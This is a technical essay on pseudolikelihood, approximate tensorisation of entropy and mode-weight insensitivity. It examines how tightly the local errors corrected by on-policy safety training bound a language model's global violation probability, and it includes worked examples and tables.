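A trainer who specifies conditionals directly must also check that they belong to some joint distribution. Yao and colleagues show that they do exactly when the ratios around every closed loop of edits multiply to 1. In one of their examples, only six combinations of two three-valued variables are possible, and these form a single loop. The product around it is 2, so no joint distribution has those conditionals. Waagepetersen gives a seemingly harmless example from spatial statistics, in which each variable is normally distributed around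 the average of its neighbours. No proper joint distribution has these conditionals, because they fit equally well after the same constant is added to every variable. A target that rescales the probabilities of whole outputs avoids the problem because it is already a joint distribution.

Language models usually satisfy positivity. Their last layer, the softmax, gives every token a probability above zero, so every sequence of a given length has some probability unless the developer removes unlikely tokens during generation. The target that divides violations by 1,000 is positive wherever the original model is, so for that target a local error of exactly zero secures the whole distribution. But if $d$ is tiny instead of zero, small errors in the conditionals can occur alongside large errors in the weights of 00 and 11.

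### Many independent samples

A trainer has a finite number of samples, so the conditionals can't be known exactly. An estimate is *consistent* if it converges to the truth as the data grow. In safety training, the trainer can collect more data by drawing more independent outputs of limited length, since a model can answer the same prompt any number of times. In other problems, such as Besag's tomato field, there is only one output to observe, and the data grow only if that output has more dependent parts.

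The standard argument for consistency assumes independent samples. As their number grows, the average log-pseudolikelihood of each candidate distribution approaches its expected value. Maximising that expected value minimises the KL divergence between the true conditionals and the candidate's, as Li and colleagues pointed out. This divergence is zero only if the candidate has the right conditional in every context that can occur, so the best-scoring candidate's conditionals converge to the true ones. *Consistent inference of a general model using the pseudo-likelihood method* (2014) relates pseudolikelihood to maximum likelihood on this basis, since both minimise a divergence between the data and the model.

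Nguyen (2017), in *Near Universal Consistency of the Maximum Pseudolikelihood Estimator for Discrete Models*, proves that the estimator is consistent for every discrete model with a bounded set of outcomes, which includes outputs of limited length from a finite vocabulary. The candidate distributions must include the true one, and each must be a genuine joint distribution. For unbounded outcomes, a quantity similar to entropy must also be finite. Nguyen defines consistency as convergence of the conditionals, and notes that several joint distributions may share them. The conditionals determine the joint distribution only if the possible outputs are also connected.

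A Boltzmann machine without hidden variables is an Ising model in which every coupling is unknown. Hyvärinen (2006) proved in *Consistency of pseudolikelihood estimation of fully visible Boltzmann machines* that pseudolikelihood is consistent for this model. With 100 variables, the model has 4,950 couplings, too many to estimate from one configuration of 100 values.

On-policy safety training differs from this setting because the samples come from the model $p$, while the correct conditionals are those of the target $r$. The target is still identified, because if $p$ gives every output a positive probability and has zero local error over its own contexts, all of its conditionals match those of $r$ and Brook's lemma gives $p = r$. It is harder to ensure that training finds the best candidate. For an Ising model, the log-pseudolikelihood is concave in the parameters, so a simple search will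 find its maximum. A neural network's training loss is not convex in its parameters, so training can stop at a point where the conditionals are still wrong. Consistency also does not establish how many samples are enough, and a violation that has never appeared in a sample may not have influenced the estimate at all.

### One large dependent sample

Most of the theory for Ising models concerns estimating the inverse temperature $\beta$ from a single configuration of $N$ variables when the couplings $J_{ij}$ are known. The pseudolikelihood has $N$ factors, but the variables are dependent, so the law of large numbers for independent data does not apply.

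Chatterjee (2007), in *Estimation in spin glasses*, proved that the pseudolikelihood estimate of $\beta$ has an error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ under two conditions. First, the overall strength of the couplings, measured by the norm of their matrix, must stay bounded as $N$ grows. Second, the *log-partition function* $F_N(\beta)$ must grow at least in proportion to $N$. This function is the logarithm of the normalising constant, defined so that it is zero when the variables are independent.

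The proof relies on a single step of the Gibbs sampler. If a configuration comes from the model and the sampler redraws one randomly chosen variable, the pair of old and new configurations has the same distribution in either order. Chatterjee used this symmetry to show that the derivative of the log-pseudolikelihood is close to zero at the true $\beta$. This holds at every temperature because the argument doesn't depend on how distant variables are correlated. But for the estimate of $\beta$ to be accurate, the derivative must also be far from zero at wrong values of $\beta$, and this can fail when the log-partition function grows too slowly.

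The estimate of $\beta$ fails in the Curie–Weiss model, where every variable interacts equally with every other and $J_{ij} = 1/N$. When $\beta$ is below 1, the average $m$ of all the variables tends to zero as $N$ grows. Chatterjee writes the equation for the estimate $x$ as $\tanh(xm) = m$. For small $m$, $\tanh(xm)$ is close to $xm$, so $x$ approaches 1 whether the true $\beta$ is 0.2 or 0.8.

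Changing the estimator would not help, because Bhattacharya and Mukherjee proved that when the log-partition function stays bounded, no method can reliably distinguish two values of $\beta$ from one configuration, however large. In the Curie–Weiss model, the configuration contains information about $\beta$ only through $\sqrt{N}m$. For large $N$, this quantity is approximately normal with variance $1/(1-\beta)$, which is 1.25 for $\beta = 0.2$ and 5 for $\beta = 0.8$. One configuration provides only one draw from this distribution, which is not enough to estimate the variance reliably. With 10,000 independent configurations, the variance could be estimated to within about 1.4%.

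In the Curie–Weiss model, one configuration is enough to estimate $\beta$ at the full rate above $\beta = 1$, where the variables depend strongly on one another. This complicates the expectation that a local method does best when dependence is weak.

Bhattacharya and Mukherjee also worked out the cases in between. If the log-partition function grows like some sequence $a_N$ around the true $\beta$, then, under mild technical conditions, the error in estimating $\beta$ is of order $1/\sqrt{a_N}$. If each variable has $D$ neighbours and every coupling between neighbours is $1/D$, the error is of order $\sqrt{D/N}$ for $\beta$ below 1 and $1/\sqrt{N}$ above it. With 10,000 variables and 100 neighbours each, the error is roughly 0.1 below 1 and 0.01 above it, up to constant factors. In their simulations on a random network of 2,000 variables, the spread of the estimates narrows at $\beta = 1$.

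The rate can also change more than once. In another of their examples, a small group of $\sqrt{N}$ variables has strong couplings and a large group of $N/2$ variables has weak ones. No consistent estimate exists below $\beta = 1$. Between 1 and 2, the small group provides enough information for an error of order $N^{-1/4}$, and above 2, the large group reduces the error to order $N^{-1/2}$.

Estimating two parameters at once is harder. *Joint estimation of parameters in Ising model* (Ghosal and Mukherjee, 2018) adds a parameter $B$ that pushes every variable towards $+1$ when positive and towards $-1$ when negative. The conditional for variable $i$ then depends on $\beta m_i + B$, where $m_i$ is the weighted sum of its neighbours. If $m_i$ is nearly the same value $t$ for all the variables, we can estimate only the sum $\beta t + B$ from the data. For example, when $t = 0.3$, the pairs $\beta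 = 0.5, B = 0.16$ and $\beta = 1, B = 0.01$ give almost the same conditionals.

Dense random networks have this problem, and Ghosal and Mukherjee prove that no consistent joint estimate exists for them. Pseudolikelihood recovers both parameters at rate $1/\sqrt{N}$ if the number of neighbours stays bounded, because $m_i$ then varies across the network. It also does so in denser networks that are irregular enough. If one parameter is known, pseudolikelihood can recover the other at this rate in all of these networks. In simulations with 100 and 200 variables, the estimates were visibly better with 4 neighbours per variable than with 50. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Panageas (2019), in *Regression from Dependent Observations*, obtain the same rate when each variable also depends on its own measured characteristics, such as a student's age or income in a friendship network, provided the dependence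 between variables is bounded but does not vanish.

A confidence interval requires knowing the distribution of the error as well as the rate. Deb (2025), in *Pivotal CLTs for Pseudolikelihood via Conditional Centering in Dependent Random Fields*, proves central limit theorems for a wide range of sparse and dense networks, including the first joint theorem for $\beta$ and $B$ in dense, irregular networks. In an Ising model with two groups of variables and couplings only between the groups, the limit is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, so an interval based on one fixed variance would be too narrow for some samples and too wide for others. Deb corrects this by dividing the error by a spread computed from the same sample, which makes the limit standard normal.

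Full maximum likelihood can also have such irregular limits. Mukherjee, Son and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Phase Transitions of the Maximum Likelihood Estimates in the p-Spin Curie-Weiss Model*, studied it when variables interact in groups of three or more. At some parameter values, the limiting distribution of the scaled error combines two halves of normal distributions with a point mass at zero. There is also a region where the maximum likelihood estimate of $\beta$ is inconsistent. Deb finds that in dense networks where all variables have similar numbers of neighbours, the pseudolikelihood estimate of a single parameter has the same limiting variance as the maximum likelihood estimate.

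### Configurations with no probability

A *hard constraint* gives some configurations zero probability, as an absolute safety rule would, whereas an Ising model gives every configuration some probability. The simplest case is the hardcore model, in which each site of a network is occupied or empty and neighbouring sites are never both occupied. The probability of an allowed configuration is proportional to a parameter $\lambda$ raised to the number of occupied sites. Similar models describe wireless networks whose neighbouring stations cannot transmit at the same time.

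A site with an occupied neighbour must be empty, so its conditional contains no information about $\lambda$. If all its neighbours are empty, the site is occupied with odds $\lambda$ to 1. Bhattacharya and Ramanan (2020), in *Parameter Estimation for Undirected Graphical Models with Hard Constraints*, show that the pseudolikelihood estimate is therefore the number of occupied sites divided by the number of empty sites whose neighbours are all empty. With 200 occupied sites and 400 such empty sites, the estimate is 0.5. Its error is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ whenever the average number of neighbours stays bounded. The constraint does little to worsen the estimate because a site can be empty whatever the state of its neighbours.

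Other constraints have no such safe value. In $k$-SAT, a formula consists of clauses that each involve $k$ true-or-false variables and forbid one of their $2^k$ combinations. An assignment is allowed if it satisfies every clause, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\beta m}$, where $m$ is the number of true variables. The task is to estimate $\beta$ from the formula and one assignment. Only *flippable* variables, which can change value without breaking a clause, help with this. The pseudolikelihood estimate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of flippable true variables to flippable false ones. With 300 flippable true variables and 100 flippable false ones, the estimate is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

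Whether enough variables are flippable depends on $k$ and on $\Delta$, the largest number of clauses any variable appears in. *Learning Hard-Constrained Models with One Sample* (Galanis, Kalavasis and Kandiros, 2023) proves that for $\beta$ near 0, learning from one sample works when $k$ is above about $6.45 \log_2 \Delta$. When $k$ is below about $\log_2 \Delta$, some formulas have only one satisfying assignment, so the sample is the same for every $\beta$. For $\Delta = 1{,}024$, these thresholds are about 65 and 10. *One-Shot Learning for k-SAT* (Galanis, Goldberg and Zhang, 2025) lowers the sufficient value to about $2 \log_2 \Delta$, or 20 in this example, ignoring smaller terms.

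The 2025 paper also proves that with a strong bias, learning can fail for much sparser formulas, with $\Delta$ as low as $k^2/2$. The proof constructs a formula that the all-true assignment satisfies, while every other satisfying assignment has at least $2n/k$ false variables out of $n$. If $\beta$ is at least $k \ln 2$, each of the others has at most $2^{-2n}$ times the weight of the all-true assignment. There are fewer than $2^n$ of them, so their total weight is less than $2^{-n}$ times that of the all-true assignment. For every such $\beta$, almost every sample is therefore the all-true assignment, in which no variable is flippable. Even exponentially many independent samples would not be enough to learn $\beta$, although drawing more samples solves the problem in the Curie–Weiss model.

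Colourings are another example. Each point of a network receives one of $q$ colours, neighbours must differ, and unknown weights make some colours more popular than others. If no point has more than $\Delta$ neighbours, Galanis, Kalavasis and Kandiros show how to learn the weights from one sample when $q > \Delta + 1$. With fewer colours, this is impossible on some networks. For example, if the network is a set of separate triangles and there are three colours, each triangle must use each colour exactly once, so the colour counts never change and the weights have no effect.

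For more general colourings, in which a list states which colours may be neighbours, weak dependence does not guarantee that the weights can be learned from one sample. Galanis and colleagues construct models that satisfy *Dobrushin's condition*, a common definition of weak dependence, and still cannot be learned this way. The condition requires that the influences of all the other variables on any one variable add up to less than 1, and it guarantees that the Gibbs sampler converges quickly. In these models, two clearly different sets of weights give distributions whose KL divergence shrinks almost exponentially with the size of the network. Their sufficient condition for learning from one sample concerns single edits. For each colour, a fixed share of the points must be free to take either that colour or a common reference colour.

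Under Dobrushin's condition, failing to learn the parameters is harmless for safety. The parameters are unlearnable because different values produce nearly the same distribution, and therefore nearly the same violation probability. In the two-token example with $d = 0$, however, the conditionals are identical but the distributions differ, so the violation probabilities can differ too.

### Safety rules as hard constraints

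The $k$-SAT and colouring thresholds do not transfer to safety training, because in those models every sample already obeys the rule and the unknown is a preference among allowed configurations. A safety trainer starts with a model that breaks the rule and wants to make violations less likely. The rates for one large sample do not transfer either. They describe how well a statistician can estimate one or two numbers in a known network of couplings, while a trainer adjusts a whole neural network using many independent outputs.

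The graph of Yao and colleagues applies directly to a target that gives violations zero probability and every allowed output some probability, with the allowed outputs as its points. Whether the target's conditionals determine it depends on which outputs the rule allows. Outputs vary in length, but filling the unused positions at the end with an end-of-text marker makes them all the same length. Deleting the last token is then a single edit, since it replaces that token with the marker. Positivity fails because no word can follow the marker. But if cutting off the end of an allowed output never creates a violation, deleting one token at a time can turn any allowed output into the empty text, and adding one token at a time can turn the empty text into any other allowed output. All allowed outputs are then connected, so the conditionals determine their proportions.

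A ban on a list of words has this property, but a rule that every answer about medicines must end with a warning does not, because cutting off the warning breaks the rule. The warning occupies different positions in answers of different lengths, and moving it one token at a time would produce garbled versions that also break the rule. Unless some other series of single-token changes connects short and long answers without breaking the rule, the conditionals don't determine their relative probability.

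A target that gives violations zero probability can also leave the local error undefined at the samples that matter most. If the model produces a violation, and every change at some position gives another violation, the target's conditional at that position is zero divided by zero. Dividing the probability of violations by 1,000, instead of setting it to zero, avoids this because the target then has a conditional in every context the model can produce. But in a context where every choice is a violation, the factor of 1,000 cancels and the target's conditional equals the original model's, so matching it does not by itself make the violation less likely.

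## How tightly local error bounds global error

Training rarely makes the conditionals match exactly. A guarantee for safety training therefore needs an inequality that limits the error of the whole distribution when the conditionals are slightly wrong. The standard one is *approximate tensorisation of entropy*. A target $r$ satisfies it with constant $C$ if, for every distribution $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) \le C \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{-i}) \,\|\, r(\cdot \mid y_{-i})\big)\Big].$$

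The left side is the global error, and the sum on the right is the local error $L$, here added up over the $n$ positions. The smallest $C$ that works for every $p$ is the *tensorisation constant* of $r$. Caputo, Menz and Tetali (2014), in *Approximate tensorization of entropy at high temperature*, looked for general conditions under which the inequality holds. They remark that many earlier papers on weakly dependent variables used the idea without stating it.

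Caputo and colleagues add the errors at each position, as in the formula above, while both Li and colleagues and Cai and Shi average over randomly chosen positions. Averaging makes the local error $n$ times smaller and the constant $n$ times larger. For outputs of 100 tokens, a constant of 2 under the sum becomes 200 under the average. With the sum, the local error between the two-token distributions with $d = 0.1$ and $d = 0.01$ is 0.289, twice the 0.144 for a single position.

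### Independent tokens

If the tokens of the target are independent, the constant is 1. To prove this, write $r(y) = \prod_i r_i(y_i)$ and split the global error with the chain rule, one token at a time:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) \,\|\, r_i\big)\Big].$$

Each term compares a next-token conditional of $p$ with $r_i$. This conditional is an average of single-position conditionals over the later tokens that $p$ might produce. Because KL divergence is convex, the divergence of this average from $r_i$ is at most the average of the divergences. Each term is therefore at most the local error at position $i$, and adding up the terms gives $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) \le L$. If the tokens of $p$ are also independent, the two sides are equal, so the bound does not hold in general if $L$ is multiplied by a constant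 below 1.

Only the target's tokens have to be independent. For example, if the target is two fair coins and $p$ is the two-token model with $d = 0.1$, the global error is 0.368 and the local error is 0.736.

The proof fails when the target's tokens depend on one another. The target's next-token conditional is then also an average over later tokens, but with weights from $r$ instead of $p$. These averages can differ even when the two distributions agree on every single-position conditional, as in the two-token example with $d = 0$.

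### Shifting weight between 00 and 11

When $d$ is above zero, moving probability between 00 and 11 changes the conditionals. To calculate the size of the change, suppose the target gives 00 and 11 equal probability, while the model splits their total probability of $1-d$ in the ratio 60:40. Under both distributions, 01 and 10 each have probability $d/2$.

For $d = 0.01$, the global error is $0.99 \times (0.6 \ln 1.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.8)$, or 0.01993. By the chain rule, this is the divergence between the two distributions of the second token plus the local error at the first position. The second token is 0 with probability 0.599 in the model and 0.5 in the target, so the divergence is 0.01973 and the local error at the first position is 0.0002. By symmetry, the second position has the same local error, so the total local error is 0.0004.

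| $d$ | Global error | Local error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0181 | 0.0037 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.00040 | 49 |
| 0.001 | 0.0201 | 0.000041 | 493 |

The ratio is about $1/(2d)$ and approaches that value as the shift gets smaller, so the target's tensorisation constant is at least 50 when $d = 0.01$.

Other errors are much easier to detect locally. If the model keeps the weights equal but disagrees too often, with $d = 0.1$ where the same target has $d = 0.01$, the global error is half the local error. The constant must cover the worst error a model could make, so a large constant does not mean that every local correction is weak.

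### What a Gibbs step removes

The local error also measures how much the Gibbs sampler for the target would improve the model's outputs. If we draw an output from $p$ and redraw the token at position $i$ from the target's conditional, the KL divergence from $r$ falls by exactly the local error at position $i$, a fact Marton (2015) uses in *Logarithmic Sobolev inequalities in discrete product spaces*. A redraw at a random position therefore removes at least $L/n$. If the constant is $C$, then $L$ is at least $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r)/C$, so every step removes at least $1/(Cn)$ of the remaining divergence.

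A small constant therefore implies fast mixing, meaning that the sampler soon produces outputs distributed almost exactly like the target's, wherever it starts. In *Optimal Mixing of Glauber Dynamics* (2020), Chen, Liu and Vigoda bound the number of steps by

$$C n \left( \ln \ln \frac{1}{r_{\min}} + \ln \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \right),$$

rounded up, where $r_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely output and $\epsilon$ is the allowed error in the probability of any event. For 100 independent tokens, with $r_{\min} = 10^{-1000}$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 1,630 steps, or 16 redraws per position. A constant of 50 would raise it to about 81,000.

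The same reasoning shows that a bottleneck makes $C$ large. If some distribution $p$ loses only a fraction $f$ of its divergence in one step, then $C$ is at least $1/(fn)$. In the two-token example with $d = 0.01$, a Gibbs step moves the weights only from 60:40 to 59.9:40.1, because the sampler seldom passes through a state where the two tokens disagree. This removes about 2% of the divergence, so $C$ must be at least 25. The direct calculation gives the sharper figure of 50.

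### A condition on pairs of positions

Finding the exact constant means searching over every possible $p$. Dobrushin's condition is easier to check because it concerns one pair of positions at a time. For positions $k$ and $i$, let $a_{ki}$ be the largest change in the conditional at $i$ that a change of the token at $k$ alone can cause. The change is measured in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Instead of requiring the influences on each position to add up to less than 1, Marton uses a variant in which the matrix $A$ of influences has norm below 1, so that it shortens every vector. Under this condition,

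$$C \le \frac{2}{\alpha\,(1 - \|A\|)^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest positive value of any single-position conditional of the target.

This bound does not depend on the length of the output. In the Curie–Weiss model, flipping one of $N$ variables changes the conditional distribution of another by at most $\beta/N$, so the norm is below $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the smallest conditional probability is about 0.27, and the constant is at most 30 whether there are a hundred variables or a million. At $\beta \ge 1$, as Caputo and colleagues note, no single constant works for every $N$.

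But the bound can be very loose. In the two-token example the norm is $1 - 2d$, so the condition holds for any $d$ between 0 and 0.5, and the bound is $1/(2d^3)$. At $d = 0.01$ the bound is 500,000, while the actual ratio for small shifts of weight is 50. The bound is loose mainly because of $\alpha$, which is small by design in safety targets. Suppose an original model writes two independent tokens, each equal to 1 with probability 0.1, and the target divides the probability of the output 11 by 1,000. The target's tokens are still almost independent, and the ratio of global to local error is at most about 1.11 for any small error. Marton's bound is about 22,000, because after a 1 the target gives another 1 a probability of only 0.00011.

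Caputo and colleagues have a bound without $\alpha$ that depends on the factor by which changing one token can multiply the conditional probabilities at another position. Rare tokens are harmless in this bound if their probability stays nearly constant across contexts. In the Curie–Weiss model, however, the simple form of their condition covers only $\beta$ up to about 0.1. It also fails for the target just described, where changing one token multiplies or divides the other's probability of being 1 by about 900.

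*Mixing times of Glauber dynamics via entropy methods* (Sinulis, 2018) restates Marton's theorem for distributions with forbidden outputs. Here $\alpha$ must be a lower bound on the probability of every possible token given any admissible choice of tokens at any set of other positions. If $\alpha$ and $1 - \|A\|$ stay above fixed positive values as the number of variables $N$ grows, the Gibbs sampler mixes in time of order $N \log N$. The paper applies this result to some colouring and hardcore models.

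A general language model almost certainly violates Dobrushin's condition. In a text that repeats a password, each character of the copy depends almost entirely on the matching character of the original. The model can write such a text with the matching characters at nearly any two positions, so nearly every influence is close to 1 in some context, and the condition counts rare contexts as much as common ones. The constant may still be small, but a developer needs another argument to show that it is.

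### The cost in samples

Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, used tensorisation to work out how well pseudolikelihood recovers a whole distribution from a finite sample. The true distribution $p$ belongs to a known class of candidates, and the estimate $\hat p$ is the candidate with the best pseudolikelihood on $m$ independent samples. Their bound is

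$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p) \le 2\, C\, R_m,$$

where $C$ is the largest constant of any candidate. The *Rademacher complexity* $R_m$ measures how well the class can fit pure noise. To compute it, give each sample a random plus or minus sign, find the candidate whose log-pseudolikelihoods correlate best with the signs, and average the result over many draws.

By a standard argument, the estimate's expected pseudolikelihood loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most $2R_m$ on average. This excess is exactly the local error, and by tensorisation the global error is at most $C$ times as large. In many classes $R_m$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the same guarantee requires 2,500 times as many samples when $C$ is 50 as when it is 1.

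$C$ needs to cover only the differences between members of the class. If every candidate in the two-token example gives 00 and 11 equal weight and only $d$ is unknown, the ratio of 50 never arises. Koehler and colleagues tested this distinction for score matching, a counterpart of pseudolikelihood for continuous variables. They fitted a distribution with two peaks to 100,000 samples. With one adjustable parameter, which could not shift weight between the peaks, score matching did about as well as maximum likelihood. When they added a parameter that could shift the weight, score matching's error grew much larger than maximum likelihood's as the peaks moved apart. A neural network can usually shift such weights, so a trainer can't count on the smaller constant.

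Li and colleagues give a corresponding result for when the number of samples is large. They assume that the class contains the true distribution and that the trainer hides randomly chosen positions of each sample and predicts them from the rest. The variance of the resulting estimate is then at most $C_P$ times that of the maximum likelihood estimate, where $C_P$ is the *Poincaré constant*, the counterpart of the tensorisation constant for very small errors. The Poincaré constant bounds the variance of any function of the output by the average variance that remains when only the hidden tokens can change. Caputo and colleagues show that $C_P$ never exceeds the tensorisation constant when both use the same convention for adding or averaging.

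Li and colleagues average over positions, so $C_P$ equals $n$ even for independent tokens when the trainer hides one token per sample. Each sample then provides information about only one of the $n$ positions. In the two-token example, $C_P$ is $1/d$. The bound is exact for the relative weight of 00 and 11, so at $d = 0.01$ a trainer needs 100 times as many samples as maximum likelihood to estimate that weight equally well.

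Their theorem for finite samples is of little practical use for text. It bounds the global error using the learned model's tensorisation constant, but the bound also includes a term that, for 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, stays above 1 until the trainer has at least $10^{281}$ samples. *LimiX* (2025), a report on models for tabular data, extends the analysis and finds that the constant never grows when the trainer hides more positions at once.

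### From local error to violation probability

In these theorems, the samples come from the data and the constant is a property of the model. In on-policy safety training, the samples instead come from the trained model $p$, and the constant is a property of the target $r$.

Cai and Shi's proof shows why the constant comes from the reference distribution $r$ while the contexts are drawn from $p$. Mathematicians usually state tensorisation for a function $f$ on the outputs, with all averages taken under $r$. Setting $f = p/r$ turns the statement into one about KL divergences. For each context, the function's entropy equals the KL divergence between the conditionals of $p$ and $r$, multiplied by the ratio of the context's probability under $p$ to its probability under $r$. Averaging over contexts from $r$ cancels the denominator and leaves an average over contexts from $p$.

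Koehler and colleagues see an advantage in the constant being a property of the model, because a learner fitting to data knows the model but not the true distribution. A safety trainer has a similar advantage because the trainer chose the target.

The remaining step merges all outputs into two groups, violations and everything else. Write $v$ for the model's violation probability and $\rho$ for the target's. Merging cannot increase the KL divergence, so

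$$v \ln \frac{v}{\rho} + (1-v) \ln \frac{1-v}{1-\rho} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) \;\le\; C L.$$

This holds for one prompt. It also holds for a set of prompts, with $v$, $\rho$ and $CL$ replaced by their averages, because the left side is convex in $v$ and $\rho$.

Suppose the target breaks the rule once in a million outputs, and the constant times the local error is 0.01. Solving the inequality for $v$ shows that the model may still break the rule with probability 0.0016, about 1,600 times as often as the target.

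| Constant × local error | Largest possible violation probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| 0.001 | 0.00023 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000038 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000027 |

To guarantee a violation probability within a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) of the target's, the trainer has to reduce $CL$ to about $\rho$. With a constant of 50 and outputs of 100 tokens, the average local error per position can be at most about $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

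A stricter target helps little, because the target's violation probability enters the bound only through its logarithm. If the target breaks the rule once in $10^{12}$ outputs instead of once in a million, and $CL$ remains 0.01, the model's largest possible violation probability falls only from 0.0016 to 0.0005.

Other ways to bound the violation probability using KL divergence are weaker. Li and colleagues, like Cai and Shi, use Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For a divergence of 0.01, it would allow a violation probability of about 0.07. Bounding the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p)$, by 0.01 would allow about 0.01. Drawing contexts from the model is therefore an advantage, all else equal.

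### Conditions on the target, the loss and the samples

The target must give violations a positive probability, because otherwise the global error and its bound are both infinite for any model that sometimes breaks the rule. If the target divides the probability of each violation by 1,000, its constant is at most 1,000 times the original model's, because the ratio of the target's probability to the original model's takes only two values, which differ by a factor of 1,000. Caputo and colleagues use a comparison of this kind, due to Holley and Stroock, to bound the constant of a distribution that is close to independent. The comparison also works in the other direction, so if the original model's constant is a million, the target's is at least 1,000.

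Dividing by a million instead of 1,000 could therefore make the constant up to 1,000 times larger while improving the bound on $v$ only slightly, so the strictest possible target may not give the best guarantee.

The training loss also has to measure the local error. A penalty on nearby violations only sums the probability the model gives them, while the local error compares the model's conditionals with the target's over all tokens. A model that answers a prompt with the same refusal every time incurs no penalty if no single edit of the refusal breaks the rule. But if the target gives that refusal a probability of 0.01, the global error is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The model is safe on that prompt but far from the target, and the inequality does not explain its safety.

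A trainer can turn the penalty into a measure of local error by adding the divergence from the original model $p_0$. Fix a context $y_{-i}$. Let $u$ be the probability that the trained model completes it with a token that makes the output a violation, and let $u_0$ be the same probability for the original model. For the target that divides violations by 1,000,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) + u \ln 1000 \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) - \ln(1 - 0.999\, u_0),$$

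where each distribution is the conditional for that position. The last term, including its minus sign, is never negative and does not depend on how the trained model fills the position. The left side is thus at least the local error in that context, and subtracting the last term gives the local error exactly. If $u_0 = 0.05$, the amount to subtract is 0.051. The trainer can compute everything in this formula by scoring the one-edit copies of a sample under both models and checking which copies break the rule.

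The local error in the inequality is an expectation over everything the model might write, not an average over the samples the trainer drew. Suppose some violations have a total probability of 0.0001. A batch of 1,000 samples misses all of them about 90% of the time. If the error on each violation is 6.9, or roughly $\ln 1000$, a batch that misses them leaves 0.00069 out of the local error. With a constant of 50, this lowers the computed bound on the global error by about 0.035.

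The penalty has the same weakness. If a trainer measures it by redrawing one token from the model's conditional distribution, the penalty's expected value is exactly $v$, because a Gibbs step leaves the model's distribution unchanged. A low expected penalty would therefore prove the model safe without any tensorisation constant, but a low batch average would not, because the average is also low when no sample in the batch lies in or next to the violation set.

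The number of samples needed to check a model against its target also depends on the constant $C$. *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Blanca, Chen, Štefankovič and Vigoda that uses whole outputs from an unknown distribution and redraws of single positions. With high probability, the test accepts if the unknown distribution equals the target and rejects if its KL divergence from the target is at least $\varepsilon$. For outputs of $n$ tokens, it needs on the order of $Cn/\varepsilon$ draws, multiplied by logarithmic factors and a factor that grows as the target's smallest conditional probability shrinks. With 100 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the leading term is 20,000 if $C = 2$ and 500,000 if $C = 50$. The test may reject a model that is close but not equal to the target, and its guarantee requires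 a known bound on $C$.

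## Separate modes that local corrections cannot reweight

When 01 and 10 are very unlikely, the single-position conditionals hardly depend on how the probability is divided between 00 and 11. Likewise, the single-position conditionals of longer outputs can be insensitive to the *mode weights*, the total probability of each mode. This matters for safety because harmful answers to a prompt may form their own mode, which the trainer wants to make rare. Statisticians first met the problem with continuous variables, where it is easier to picture.

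### Score matching and the size of separate peaks

The *score* of a continuous distribution is the slope of its log density, $\frac{d}{dx} \log p(x)$. Taking the slope removes the normalising constant, which also cancels in Besag's conditionals. Score matching fits a model by minimising the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the model's score and the data's.

Suppose two normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −4 and 4, are mixed in the proportions 50:50 or 20:80. Near either centre, almost all the density comes from one component. Changing that component's weight multiplies the density there by a nearly constant factor, which barely affects the score, the slope of the log density. At $x = 4$, the scores of the two mixtures differ by less than $10^{-13}$. They differ by 2.4 at the midpoint, but the 50:50 mixture is about 1,500 times less dense there than at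 its peaks, so very few samples land nearby. The Fisher divergence, which is the mean squared difference between the scores over samples from the 50:50 mixture, is therefore only about 0.0004. Moving the centres to −6 and 6 lowers it to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, while the KL divergence between the mixtures stays at about 0.22.

*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes both versions of the problem. If a region of zero density separates the components, the score matching loss is the same for any weights. If the density between them is positive, score matching is consistent, but a sample may contain too few points from the gap to determine the weights. The two-token example illustrates the first case at $d = 0$ and the second at $d = 0.001$. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi,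 2026) credits Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020) with demonstrating that the Fisher divergence between one-dimensional mixtures with different weights vanishes as the components move apart.

*Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the Fisher divergence for discrete variables. It replaces the slope with the relative change in probability when one variable moves to the next value. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, but it can be tiny when the weights are badly wrong. The paper illustrates this with a mixture of two Poisson distributions.

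Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, also learn scores, yet they often get the weights right. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that a diffusion model learns a score for every noise level, and that adding noise makes the modes overlap without changing their weights. In the example above, noise that shrinks the centres to −1 and 1 while keeping the variance at 1 raises the Fisher divergence from 0.0004 to about 0.15. For Gaussian mixtures in any dimension, the paper proves that, under mild conditions, a small loss averaged over noise levels implies a small error in the weights. It also finds that a poor choice of noise levels can weaken this effect and make a model give one mode too much weight.

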